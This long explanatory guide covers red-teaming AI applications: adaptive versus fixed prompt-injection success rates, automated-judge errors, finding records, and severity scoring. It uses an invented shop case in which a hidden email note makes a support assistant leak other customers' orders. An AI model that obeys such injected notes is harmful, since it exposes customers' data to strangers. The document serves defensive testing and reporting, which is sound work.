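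Several recent experiments compare the two. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces for testing agents. They developed the attacks on some tasks and measured them on others. This matters because testers who pick their best attack and report the score that made them pick it will usually overstate its success rate. *IterInject* (2026) describes software that revised failed attacks on four models, with 248 cases for each model.

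*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven browser agents in 1,024 tasks, using injections that were mostly planted by attackers on real web pages. If the original injection failed, other models rewrote it using feedback from the agent's run, for up to 64 attempts in all. A checker then examined the agent's answer or changes in the simulated application. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gave an automated attacker up to 601 attempts at each AgentDojo scenario. It used 949 scenarios for Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and 97 for Claude Haiku 5.5.

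| Experiment | Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11% | 81% |
| *IterInject* | Four models combined | 2% | 64% |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Qwen3.6-35B | 10.4% | 68.2% |
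| Damianakis and Psounis | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4.1% | 6.2% |

The gap is large in every row but the last. However, in most of these comparisons the adaptive attacker gets more attempts as well as new wording. The repeated-attempts formula allows a rough check on the browser results. If rewriting had no effect, 64 independent attempts could have broken at most about 27% of the tasks for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Kimi K2. The actual figures were far higher, so rewriting must account for much of the increase. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the maximum is 93%, so repetition alone could in principle explain nearly the whole increase.

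Success rates also vary with the attacker's goal. Sonnet 5 gave the attacker's preferred answer in 41% of the tasks where that was the goal, but changed something in the application in only 8% of the tasks that required it. The second figure matters more to a shop that worries about emails and refunds.

The Haiku results differ by only two scenarios, six against four, which is too small to mean much. They might show that the model is robust, or that the attacker was weak, because Damianakis and Psounis used the same mid-sized open model to write the attacks against both targets. Search strategy also made a difference. With the same 529 attempts per scenario against Qwen3.6-35B, one strategy broke 67% of the scenarios and another broke 43%.

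Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested how the attacker's strength affects the results. In each of 100 scenarios, the attacker tried to make an agent call a tool unrelated to the user's request. Sixteen cooperating attack agents shared a budget of up to 320 attempts per scenario. In the main comparison, when three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted through 150 attempts in all 100 scenarios. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted through 150 attempts in 87 scenarios and through the full budget in 66. An upper bound on the attack's success rate, calculated after a run with no successes, would not have predicted this, because it applies only to further attempts of the same kind by the same attacker.

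These figures do not transfer directly to a finished application, because Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences outside the Gemini models for the main experiment. In a smaller test with those defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts against Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the four Gemini models. The scenarios, attacking model and budget differed from those in the main experiment, so the low figure does not measure how much the defences help.

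Adaptive tests can also give the attacker advantages that a stranger emailing the shop, who sees only the replies, would not have. Damianakis and Psounis call their own setup deliberately permissive because the attacker knows the user's task, sees the agent's tool calls and can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing.

The shop should ask for both kinds of result. The rate for one exact email under fixed conditions is better for comparing versions of the application, including at a retest. The adaptive result better reflects what a determined attacker could do, but it means little unless the testers state the number of attempts, who or what wrote them, and what the attacker could see. A sentence such as "two testers and one model made 300 attempts in three days, seeing only the replies, and found five emails that worked" would be enough. The testers should then send each of those five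 emails another 50 times, because the run that revealed it is a biased sample.

### Errors by automated judges

An automated judge, the program or model that decides which attempts succeeded, can miss real successes and can flag failures as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for the rate it will report on average:

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true success rate is α. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge correctly labels as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly labels as successes.

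False positives distort the measured rate most when the true rate is low, because the judge has more failures to misclassify. Suppose a judge correctly flags 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The measured rate would be 11.8% if the true rate were 8%, and about 5.9% if the true rate were 1%. At the 1% rate, the judge would flag nine of the ten real leaks in 1,000 attempts and about 50 harmless replies, so roughly five out of six flagged replies would be harmless. Even if the attack never worked, the measured rate would be 5%, and the shop would almost never see 299 clean attempts in a row.

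Testers who know the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

When the attack's success rate is low, a small error in the judge's estimated false positive rate can change the corrected result substantially. If the false positive rate is 4% rather than 5%, a reported 5.9% corresponds to a true rate of about 2%, twice the earlier estimate.

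A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, with a judge that correctly classifies about 80% of the replies from each. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system, so the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The same could happen when the shop changes its system prompt. If the new version refuses politely but repeats the order number from the attacker's email, the judge may mistake these refusals for leaks and count more leaks than before.

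For the order leak, the shop can mostly avoid the problem by searching replies for the planted address. That doesn't work for cruel replies to distressed customers, because a person or a model has to judge the tone. A tester should then read every flagged reply before counting it, and a random sample of the others to see what the judge missed.

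## What the record of a finding must contain

After 50 emails and four leaks, the testers know roughly how often their attack works, but the engineer who has to fix the flaw was not there and may not open the ticket for weeks. The record must contain enough detail for that engineer to repeat the attack, recognise the leak and find its cause without asking the testers.

### The fields of a conventional finding

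OWASP's *Reporting*, part of its guide to testing web applications, suggests giving each finding a reference number, a title, ratings, a detailed description, instructions for fixing it, and supporting material such as an image or video. OWASP wants the description to give the engineer enough information to act. The software company Synopsys also includes the affected web addresses, the user roles involved, and the steps to reproduce the fault.

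OWASP's *How to Write an Application Code Review Finding* recommends a title that captures the issue clearly, briefly and convincingly for its intended readers. "Order lookup returns any customer's order" is a good title because it points the engineer to the code that needs changing. "Prompt injection in the support assistant" is also clear and brief, but it describes a problem that nobody can fully fix.

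These fields are usually enough for an ordinary web flaw. But the assistant's replies vary, so an engineer could follow accurate steps for the shop's leak and still not reproduce it.

### What an AI-enabled application adds

*Reporting and Communication*, a chapter of an online handbook for AI red teams, lists four core parts of an AI finding: the exact attack text, the model and its settings, the success rate, and the model's unedited output. Its example records GPT-4o, a temperature of 0.7, version 2.1 of the system prompt, and 15 successes in 20 attempts. If an engineer can't repeat an attack because the tester left out the system prompt or temperature, the handbook calls the finding "effectively a hallucination of the red team process".

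Those four parts would be enough for a simple chatbot. The shop's assistant also retrieves earlier messages and calls tools, so its testers need to record more.

The record of a finding must include the model's exact version as well as its name. Without the version, an engineer who later finds that the attack no longer works cannot tell whether a repair stopped it or the provider changed the model.

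The access route is the path the attack text took to reach the model. The testers sent an email, which went through the shop's text extraction before the application added it to the prompt. An engineer in a hurry might paste the hidden note into the provider's chat page instead. That page has no order lookup to misuse, so the attack would fail and the engineer might close the ticket.

Developers edit system prompts often, and one new sentence can change how a model responds to an attack. The testers should therefore save the version they attacked, along with the tool descriptions, which the model also reads. They should also record the model's settings. An attack that worked four times in 50 might never work at a temperature of zero, or might work nearly every time.

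The record must also contain the whole conversation, since an attacker may build up to a request over several messages and the last one may look harmless. In *Proprietary Problems*, a study for Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) compared single-message attacks with attacks over longer conversations. The two kinds of test ranked the same models differently and revealed different failures.

OWASP advises testers to clean up the output of their tools before reporting it. This works for a list of open network ports, but the attack text should be left unedited, as the misspelled Comet exploit showed. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a screenshot of each successful attack. At the shop, a screenshot of the email would not show the hidden note, so the testers have to attach the original email file.

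The institute also suggests placing a proxy, a program that records traffic, between the tester and the application. The proxy captures the failed attempts too, which the engineer needs in order to check the success rate.

The application may have retrieved other text that affected the result. Redfox Cybersecurity's *How to write a pentest report for an AI application with template* gives the example of a tester who uploads a PDF containing a hidden instruction and labels it as coming from an internal knowledge base. The record of such an attack needs the file, its label and the passages that the model received, because someone may edit or delete the file before the engineer looks for it.

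A tool-call log lists each function the model requested, the details it supplied and the result. Without the log, a reader may be unable to tell whether the model got a leaked address from the order database, read it in an earlier email or made it up. The log also shows when the assistant looked up the wrong order but left the address out of its reply.

Finally, the record should include the number of attempts and successes, any attempts the testers excluded, and how they judged success. "The attack worked repeatedly" gives the shop nothing to compare with a later test. If a model judged the replies, the record should also include that model's version and instructions, since another judge might count successes differently.

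### The FLARE-AI survey and form

Volunteers who report flaws in AI products also have to decide how much to write down. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems from AI developers, security organisations and public incident databases. They consulted 49 experts in 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between June and August 2025. They used the results to design an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI.

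The number of fields in the 12 forms ranged from 7 to 53, but longer forms did not always gather more kinds of information:

| Form | Total fields | Required fields | Kinds of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's form for security flaws | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| OpenAI's form for harmful content | 12–15 | 6–9 | 8 |
| US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 28–45 | 18–20 | 17 |
| Framework from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body | 29 | 7 | 21 |
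| MITRE ATLAS, a US catalogue of attacks on AI | 53 | 15 | 19 |
| FLARE-AI | 17–30 | 6 | 22 |

Most of the 12 forms ask only for the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also need the model's version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, which can determine which laws apply. Claude, for example, has several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products.

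The survey also found that researchers often did not know that a form existed or whether it covered their flaw. Only 3 of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Recipients wanted to know whether the reporter had already made the flaw public, or soon would, but only two forms had a field for this.

Security researchers warned that too many required fields on a form would discourage reporting, while developers wanted enough detail to reproduce a flaw and send it to the right team. Recipients of reports also preferred fixed categories that software can sort, but reporters wanted room to describe something new.

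FLARE-AI shows reporters only the fields that apply to them. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which of four report types the reporter fills in, such as a vulnerability report or an account of a real incident. Six fields are required, and the full form has up to 30. Many fields combine a menu with free text, and a reporter who does not know the model can choose "unknown". The finished report is also available as structured data that other organisations' software can read and that reporters can send to several recipients at once.

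Steps to reproduce the flaw, session identifiers and statistics about repeated attempts are all optional, so a valid report can give an engineer no steps to repeat. The paper's sample record describes an attack that extracted part of OpenAI's ada and babbage models, but its system field names GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same field groups ChatGPT, the API and a test page together, although the attack works only through the API. An engineer would have to work out from the free text which model to test and how to reach it.

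Longpre and colleagues had security researchers use early versions of the form to report real flaws they had found, and removed obstacles such as confusing terms. They have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. The survey covers forms for people who mostly report without a contract, so it does not show what paid testers deliver.

The shop can get complete records more easily than a developer who depends on volunteers, because it pays its testers and gives them the logs. Its contract can make every field compulsory. Writing records still takes time from testing, so the testers should have a script save the version, settings and tool calls for each attempt. A person has to write the expected behaviour, which some of the academics whom Longpre and colleagues consulted suggested recording beside the observed behaviour. This is especially useful where staff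 could disagree about whether a reply is a fault.

### Reports and templates from testing firms

Abacus Group's *Large Language Model and Generative AI Penetration Testing Report* (2024) gave one client the results of just under four weeks of testing on an application that answered questions about phone call transcripts. It listed eight findings, four of moderate risk and four of low risk. One concerned unsafe output from the model, and another personal information in conversation logs. The other six were ordinary web weaknesses, such as outdated encryption settings and missing security headers.

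Each entry has a title, a category, ratings, a summary, evidence, a technical explanation, recommendations, references and the affected addresses. It also states whether the testers exploited the weakness or only detected it. If they only detected it, the entry gives their confidence in the detection as a percentage, which a reader could easily mistake for an attack success rate.

The report's key to these entries has no field for the model version, the settings or the number of attempts, although the report lists the network address of the testers' machine. A caption says off-topic requests were "mostly rejected", which could mean 60% or 99% of them. Abacus Group may well record more now. A buyer can find out by asking for a recent sample report before signing and checking whether its own engineers could repeat one of the attacks.

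Some firms publish blank templates. Testers using Bishop Fox's free collection, *LLM Integration & Application Findings Templates*, choose the template that matches the type of problem and fill it in. The collection did not change between February and November 2024, according to its catalogue entry, Ecosyste.ms' *LLM Testing Findings Templates*. Anyone using a template that old should check that it has room for tool calls.

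Automated tools often produce a short report and a detailed one. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes a PDF summary for executives and a spreadsheet detailing every attempt. The shop's engineers need the spreadsheet, but a buyer who asks only for "the report" may get the PDF.

### Secrets, personal data and working attacks

A complete record is risky to share because it contains the system prompt, a working attack and perhaps some customers' details. Support staff and contractors may be able to read it in the defect tracker. OWASP advises testers to mask passwords, personal information and card numbers, and to encrypt the report, but encryption does not protect anything copied from the report into a ticket.

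The shop should therefore divide the record between the ticket and a restricted folder. The ticket can hold the description, affected component, effect, counts and recommendation, with a link to the folder, which contains the emails, prompts and logs. FLARE-AI divides information similarly: public incident databases receive only public information, and developers receive the full technical details.

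Passwords and keys should not appear in either place. The testers can record which account a password opens and where they found it, and the shop should then change the password. Masking has to cover every copy, including logs and attachments. Abacus Group removed its client's name from the published report but left the name of a contact person readable.

If real customers' details appear in the evidence, the testers can replace each person's details with a consistent label, such as "Customer A", so that the engineer can still see who received whose data. Planted data doesn't need masking, which is another reason to use it. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends keeping test records for a set period under the organisation's rules for confidential documents. The shop has agreed that the testers will delete any real personal data by 26 February, but the shop should keep the evidence containing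 planted data until someone has retested the repair.

If a ticket includes the hidden note used in an attack, an AI tool that the shop uses to sort tickets or write code may read the note and follow it. The ticket should describe the attack without quoting the note, and the exact text should stay in a folder that the AI tool cannot open.

Testers must not attach child sexual abuse material to any record, even as evidence, because possessing or sending it may be a crime. FLARE-AI blocks such reports and directs people to the proper authorities. The child-safety experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted recommended a separate report that identifies the affected model but contains none of the material.

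### The record for the shop's assistant

The shop's testers measured two things. They sent the hidden note 50 times, and they called the order lookup directly through the assistant's service account. Before they finish the record, the manager responsible for the assistant should check it for factual errors, as the Japanese institute recommends. The completed record could look like this, with invented details:

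| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reference and title | SA-07: Order lookup returns any customer's order, and an email can trigger it |
| Date and environment | 14 January 2027, on the copy of the application with the live settings |
| Affected component | Order-lookup function and its service account |
| Access route | Email from an invented customer to the support mailbox |
| Model and version | Example Model 4, version 2026-12-08, the same before and after the test |
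| System prompt | Version 31, attached with the tool descriptions |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed random seed |
| What an attacker needs | An email account and a valid order number. The shop numbers its orders in sequence. |
| Steps | Clear the sender's message history. Send the attached email unchanged. Search the reply for the planted address. Repeat 50 times. |
| Retrieved content | Returns policy, version 12. No earlier messages. |
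| Expected behaviour | The lookup refuses any order that does not belong to the sender. |
| Observed behaviour | The reply gives the name, address and contents of order 48190, which belongs to another invented customer. |
| Tool calls | The model requested order 48190 in nine attempts, and the lookup returned it every time. |
| Attempts and successes | 50 attempts, 4 successes, none excluded (8%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 19%) |
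| How testers judged success | The reply contains the full planted address. A tester also read all 50 replies. |
| Direct check of the lookup | The testers requested one order for each of the 20 invented customers. The lookup returned all 20. |
| Effect | A stranger can obtain customers' names, addresses and purchases by email. |
| Recommendation | Make the lookup confirm in code that the order belongs to the sender, after the mail system has checked that the sender's address is not forged. Also remove invisible text from emails, which makes this attack harder but does not repair the lookup. |
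| Category and severity | For the testers and the shop to agree |
| Evidence | Original email, all 50 replies, full prompts and tool-call logs, in the restricted folder. Planted data only. |

The email usually fails, but the direct check reproduces the underlying fault on the first try. The tool-call log shows that the lookup returned the wrong order more than twice as often as was apparent from the replies.

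## Classifying a finding and rating its severity

When the testers recorded SA-07, the leak of other customers' orders, they left its category and severity to be decided with the shop. The category is the kind of weakness, and the severity is an estimate of how much harm an attacker could do with it.

### What category labels are for

A category label is a code from a shared list. One testing firm might title a finding "Order lookup returns any customer's order" and another "Broken access control in support agent". If both add the same code, the shop can find the two tickets with one search. Repeated labels also expose design problems. Ten tickets in two years for missing authorisation checks suggest that the shop's developers need a standard way to write those checks. Compliance staff also use labels to match findings to the controls in a standard.

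The main lists classify different things, so one finding can have a correct label from each. OWASP lists risks to an application, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists faults in software and hardware, and ATLAS lists attackers' techniques.

### OWASP's two lists

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the categories in order. The shop examples are invented.

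| Code | Category | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | Prompt injection | The assistant obeys the hidden note about merged parcels. |
| LLM02:2026 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address. |
| LLM03:2026 | Excessive agency | The assistant's account can read every order. |
| LLM04:2026 | Supply chain | The shop installs a model component that someone has tampered with. |
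| LLM05:2026 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker plants false examples in the data used to train the model. |
| LLM06:2026 | Unbounded consumption | A few emails run up a large model bill. |
| LLM07:2026 | Misinformation | The assistant invents a delivery date. |
| LLM08:2026 | Hidden context exposure | A reply reveals the system prompt or tool descriptions. |
| LLM09:2026 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind retrieval returns a stranger's messages. |
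| LLM10:2026 | Improper output handling | A script in a reply runs in the staff console. |

The order leak fits the first three categories equally well, so two careful testers could label it differently. The category code also needs its edition year, because LLM07 meant system prompt leakage in the 2025 edition and now means misinformation.

A category's rank in the OWASP list is a poor guide to the severity of a particular finding. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that OWASP based three-quarters of the ranking on a vote by practitioners and one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That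 is plausible, although some databases may also file injections under their effects, such as a data leak. In either case, the ranking describes applications in general. Improper output handling ranked last, but if it lets a script take over a staff account, it could be the worst finding in the shop's report.

OWASP has a separate list for agents, with codes from ASI01 to ASI10. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes categories including goal hijacking (ASI01), tool misuse (ASI02), identity and privilege abuse (ASI03), and memory poisoning (ASI06). Other categories cover problems that a simple chatbot cannot have, such as forged messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to the next. According to Invicti, the first list covers a model that serves as a component of an application, and the second covers a model that acts.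 The shop's assistant does both, so its testers could label the hidden note ASI01 and the overpowered account ASI03.

### CWE and ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains both CWE and ATLAS. Its *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* (April 2026) groups 17 CWE entries that matter for AI products. Only four are specific to AI, including CWE-1427 (prompt injection). The other 13 are ordinary faults such as cross-site scripting (CWE-79), in which an attacker's script runs on a page that other people view.

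For the order leak, the most useful entry is CWE-862, missing authorisation, because it identifies what the engineer needs to repair. CWE-250, execution with unnecessary privileges, describes the shared account, and MITRE gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. CWE-1427 describes how the attacker got in. MITRE acknowledges that it is still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the underlying weaknesses, and that many public reports of AI vulnerabilities ultimately stem from familiar faults. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* advises people choosing a label to consider whether the weakness is unique to AI or a general one that happens to appear there.

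A finding can fall under more than one CWE entry. A November 2026 record in the database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, concerns an Amazon coding agent that could run an attacker's commands after repeating hostile text. Amazon classified the flaw under both CWE-1427 and CWE-78, the entry for operating-system command injection.

The shop should check whether its tracker imports the CWE list automatically. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October, changes the data format in ways that can break such imports. MITRE released version 4.21 the same day for software that still needs the old format.

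ATLAS describes what the attacker did, which helps the people who monitor the assistant more than the engineer who repairs it. Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051, according to the cross-references in *Prompt Injection*. SA-07 could therefore carry CWE-862 as its main label, with CWE-250, CWE-1427, LLM01:2026 and AML.T0051 as secondary labels. Testers can look up some of these labels in an appendix to the 2026 Top 10, which maps its categories to nine other frameworks, including CWE and ATLAS.

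### The CVSS score of the order leak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, maintains it. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) explains that the base score in version 3 comes from eight metrics, each with a formal definition and a fixed set of values. A score up to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High, and 9.0 or more is Critical.

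Under version 3.1, the order leak has these values:

| Metric | Value and reason | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network: anyone can send an email | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity | Low or high, depending on the reading | 0.77 or 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None: the attacker needs no account at the shop | 0.85 |
| User interaction | None: the assistant replies by itself | 0.85 |
| Scope | Unchanged: one application controls both the lookup and the orders | Selects the formula |
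| Confidentiality | High: sequential order numbers put every order within reach | 0.56 |
| Integrity | None: the attacker changes no records | 0 |
| Availability | None: the service keeps running | 0 |

With low attack complexity, the calculation is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60

The sum is just under 7.5, and CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the score is 7.5 (High). With high attack complexity, exploitability falls to about 2.22 and the score drops to 5.9 (Medium).

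Other metrics also leave room for judgement. If the attacker could obtain only a few unimportant details, the confidentiality loss would be low and the score 5.3. A rater who considers the order database a separate system, with its own security authority, would choose changed scope and get 8.6. The shop should record the value of every metric as well as the score, so that people can see where they disagree.

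### Attack complexity when an attack works 8% of the time

The CVSS 3.1 definitions support rating the attack complexity as either low or high. Complexity is low when an attacker can expect repeatable success. It is high when success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control and takes measurable effort. One of the specification's examples of high complexity is repeating an attack to win a race condition. The hidden note looks similar, because the attacker can't control which words the model picks and needs 12 or 13 emails per leak on average.

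Low still seems the better choice for the shop. Sending another email takes almost no effort or money and needs no preparation. At 8% per attempt, 50 emails have about a 98% chance of at least one leak, and even at 3%, near the bottom of the confidence interval, the chance is 78%. The lookup itself is also reliable, since it returned the wrong order every time the model requested it. High would be reasonable if repeated attempts were difficult or expensive, for instance if the mail service blocked a sender after two odd messages or every attempt required a new purchase.

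Published ratings follow no settled rule for the attack complexity of prompt injection. GitLab rated the complexity of one prompt injection flaw as low in an October 2026 record in the GCVE vulnerability database. In its worked examples for agents, OWASP rates the complexity of one injection as low and another as high, because the second requires the attacker to craft a message that gets past one agent and crashes the next.

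The choice matters less in CVSS 4.0, which has a separate metric, attack requirements, for conditions the attacker does not control, including the need to launch an attack several times. The order leak scores 8.7 without such a requirement and 8.2 with one, so it is High either way. This is another reason to distrust the Medium rating from version 3.1.

Neither version has a metric for an attack's success rate, so an attack that works 8% of the time can score the same as one that works 80% of the time. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites a related finding by Bahar and Wazan that version 3.1's metrics vary too little between individual attacks on language models. At the shop, for example, every hostile email arrives over the network, comes from a sender without privileges, and needs nobody to click, so most of the difference between scores has to come from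 the attack's effect. The ticket should list the success rate beside the score.

### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft rates prompt injection in its own AI products by its effect and by how much the victim has to do. An injection that extracts another user's data, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything and Important if the victim has to click. The order leak would be Critical, because the customer whose address leaks doesn't have to do anything. Microsoft also considers how easy an injection is to exploit, so it might lower the rating for an unreliable attack.

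This scheme is quick to use, and nobody has to argue about attack complexity. But it is coarse, since a leak of one order and a leak of the whole database could both be rated Critical.

Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability. OWASP gives hidden context exposure its own category, but Invicti reports that severity in that category ranges from informational to critical, depending on what the exposure makes possible. The two positions differ less than they appear to. Disclosure of the shop's system prompt would hardly matter if the prompt contained only instructions to be polite, but it would be a serious finding under either approach if the prompt contained the service account's password.

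### AIVSS and the order leak

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a CVSS score and adds points for what an agent can do. Version 0.8 came out on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. OWASP requires a base score from CVSS 4.0, so the shop cannot use its 7.5. The formula is:

AIVSS = (base + (10 − base) × F/10 × T) × M

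F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if attackers already use an exploit, 0.97 if someone has shown that the exploit works and 0.5 if it is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

The shop's assistant would score 1 for autonomy, because nobody approves its replies, and 1 each for control by natural language, variable behaviour and memory that lasts between conversations. Its limited tools, its narrow view of its surroundings and its partly traceable decisions would score 0.5 each. It uses one fixed identity, works with no other agents and cannot modify itself, so the last three factors are 0. F is therefore 5.5. With a base of 8.2, a demonstrated exploit and no effective mitigation, the result is:

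(8.2 + 1.8 × 0.55 × 0.97) × 1 ≈ 9.2

The same finding now has very different ratings:

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| CVSS 3.1, high attack complexity | 5.9, Medium |
| CVSS 3.1, low attack complexity | 7.5, High |
| CVSS 4.0, repeated attempts needed | 8.2, High |
| AIVSS 0.8 | 9.2, Critical |
| Microsoft | Critical |

AIVSS includes factors that CVSS leaves out. OWASP sensibly advises that when the agent's abilities account for most of the score, the team should restrict the agent, because patching the flaw alone will not help much. In the order leak, nearly all of the score comes from the base, which fits the recommendation to repair the lookup.

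The formula has some odd effects, though. The fixed identity scores 0 even though the shared account is a large part of the problem. Requiring staff to approve every reply would stop many leaks, but the score would fall only from 9.2 to 9.0, which is still Critical, unless the rater also counted the approval as a mitigation. Most factors describe the agent rather than the flaw, so they would be much the same for every finding in the assistant. With F at 5.5 and no mitigation, every flaw with a base score of 3.5 or more becomes High or Critical. Applied literally, the formula gives 5.3 even to a flaw with a base score of zero.

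OWASP describes the lowest mitigation value as provisional and warns users not to average scores or rank findings by decimals within a severity band. For now, AIVSS is better as a checklist for discussing an agent than as a score for ordering the shop's repairs. If the shop's other tickets use CVSS 3.1, it should rate SA-07 as 7.5 (High) and note both the 8% success rate and that the attacker can resend the email freely.

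### Attack chains made of minor weaknesses

Rating each part of a chain separately can hide the danger. If the order leak were filed as three separate tickets, a reader would see nothing urgent. The first part, an email with invisible text, harms nobody by itself. The second, a model that obeys a stranger, does little damage if it only changes the wording of that stranger's reply. Neither has any impact under CVSS, so both score 0. The third, the missing check in the lookup, is worse, but an attacker would need the service account's password to exploit it directly, and requiring such high privileges lowers its score to 4.9 (Medium).

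Under FIRST's user guide for CVSS 3.1, a rater can give a chain of vulnerabilities one combined score, based on how hard the first step is to exploit and the impact of the last. Here, anyone can send the email and the lookup exposes every order, so the chain scores 7.5. The same method suits the Quarkslab chain, where a flaw in displaying the model's text led to control of the platform.

Nagaraja and Bahsi developed a more detailed method and applied it to a model of a healthcare assistant. They draw a tree for each attacker goal, such as obtaining patients' records. The branches show which steps are alternatives, which must all succeed, and which must happen in order. They give each step a CVSS exploitability score, combine the scores along each path, and assign the impact once, to the attacker's goal. They then work out how much harder each possible defence would make a path. Many different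 threats shared a few paths and choke points. They analysed a design and did not attack a real system, and a full set of trees would be too much work for most two-week tests. But drawing one path for each serious finding is quick and shows which repair would block that path.

A chain's rating should cover only steps that the testers demonstrated or could support with strong evidence. Almost any small flaw becomes Critical if the rater may invent the rest of the attack. Testers should use the success rate of the whole chain, which is 8% for the order leak, not the higher rate at which the model requests the wrong order.

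Each weakness in the chain should keep its own score alongside the chain's score. Once engineers have fixed the lookup, the shop can lower the hidden note's priority while still recording that the assistant is vulnerable to injection.

### Harmful content

CVSS measures losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A cruel reply to a grieving customer causes none of these, so it would score 0. In *Beyond CVSS*, written for the bug bounty company Intigriti, Barlow (2026) argues that such findings need a scale based on outcomes. CVSS 4.0 has a Safety metric, but it concerns predictable physical injury from exploiting a technical flaw. Barlow keeps CVSS for security findings, such as an injection that makes a chatbot return another customer's order.

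Under her approach, the client and testers define severity by the type of harm, the audience, the likely exposure and the client's worst case. For example, hateful language in marketing for a children's book is far worse for a company than the same words on an internal page. The cleverness of the jailbreak should not affect the rating. Intigriti sells this kind of custom scale, but the argument is sound regardless. Microsoft takes a simpler approach, deciding only whether a content problem is in scope for investigation and giving it no severity. That works for filtering incoming reports, but the shop could not use it to decide which of six content findings to fix first.

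The shop could agree on a scale like this before the test:

| Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Critical | The assistant encourages a customer to self-harm. |
| High | An ordinary message gets a cruel reply or a false promise of a large refund. |
| Medium | The assistant insults a customer who has provoked it, or gives wrong information that costs a customer a little money. |
| Low | The assistant writes something rude only because the tester asked for it, and nobody else sees it. |

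Frequency is also measured differently for this kind of finding, by how many people will receive the harmful reply. An attacker keeps trying until one email succeeds, but a distressed customer usually writes once. If 500 distressed customers write each month and 2% get a cruel answer, the shop will hurt about ten people a month without any attacker. The testers should therefore estimate the rate of harmful replies from realistic messages, and the shop should supply the number of distressed customers.

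### Severity scores from language models

Scoring takes time and expertise, so companies are tempted to use a language model for it. Feng and colleagues tested eight models on 240 vulnerability reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform. The researcher who found each flaw and the affected vendor had already agreed on its CVSS values. The models scored the reports under up to four styles of prompt.

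The best combinations chose the right severity level for 119 of the 240 reports. Answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 94. Every combination rated at least 45% of the reports too high, and the worst rated 91% of them too high. When the prompt included a worked example, no model correctly rated more than one of the 25 Low reports. Systematic inflation is more harmful than random errors would be, because it pushes minor problems ahead of serious ones.

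Feng and colleagues trace the errors to three causes: models treated potential harm as if the report had demonstrated it, mistook a large impact for a change of scope, and assumed the worst when information was missing. One report showed that a user could change an account's email address without entering a password. A more advanced model inferred a full account takeover, which the reporter had never claimed, and scored it 6.1. When Feng and colleagues restructured the report to separate claims from observed effects, the same model scored it 4.2.

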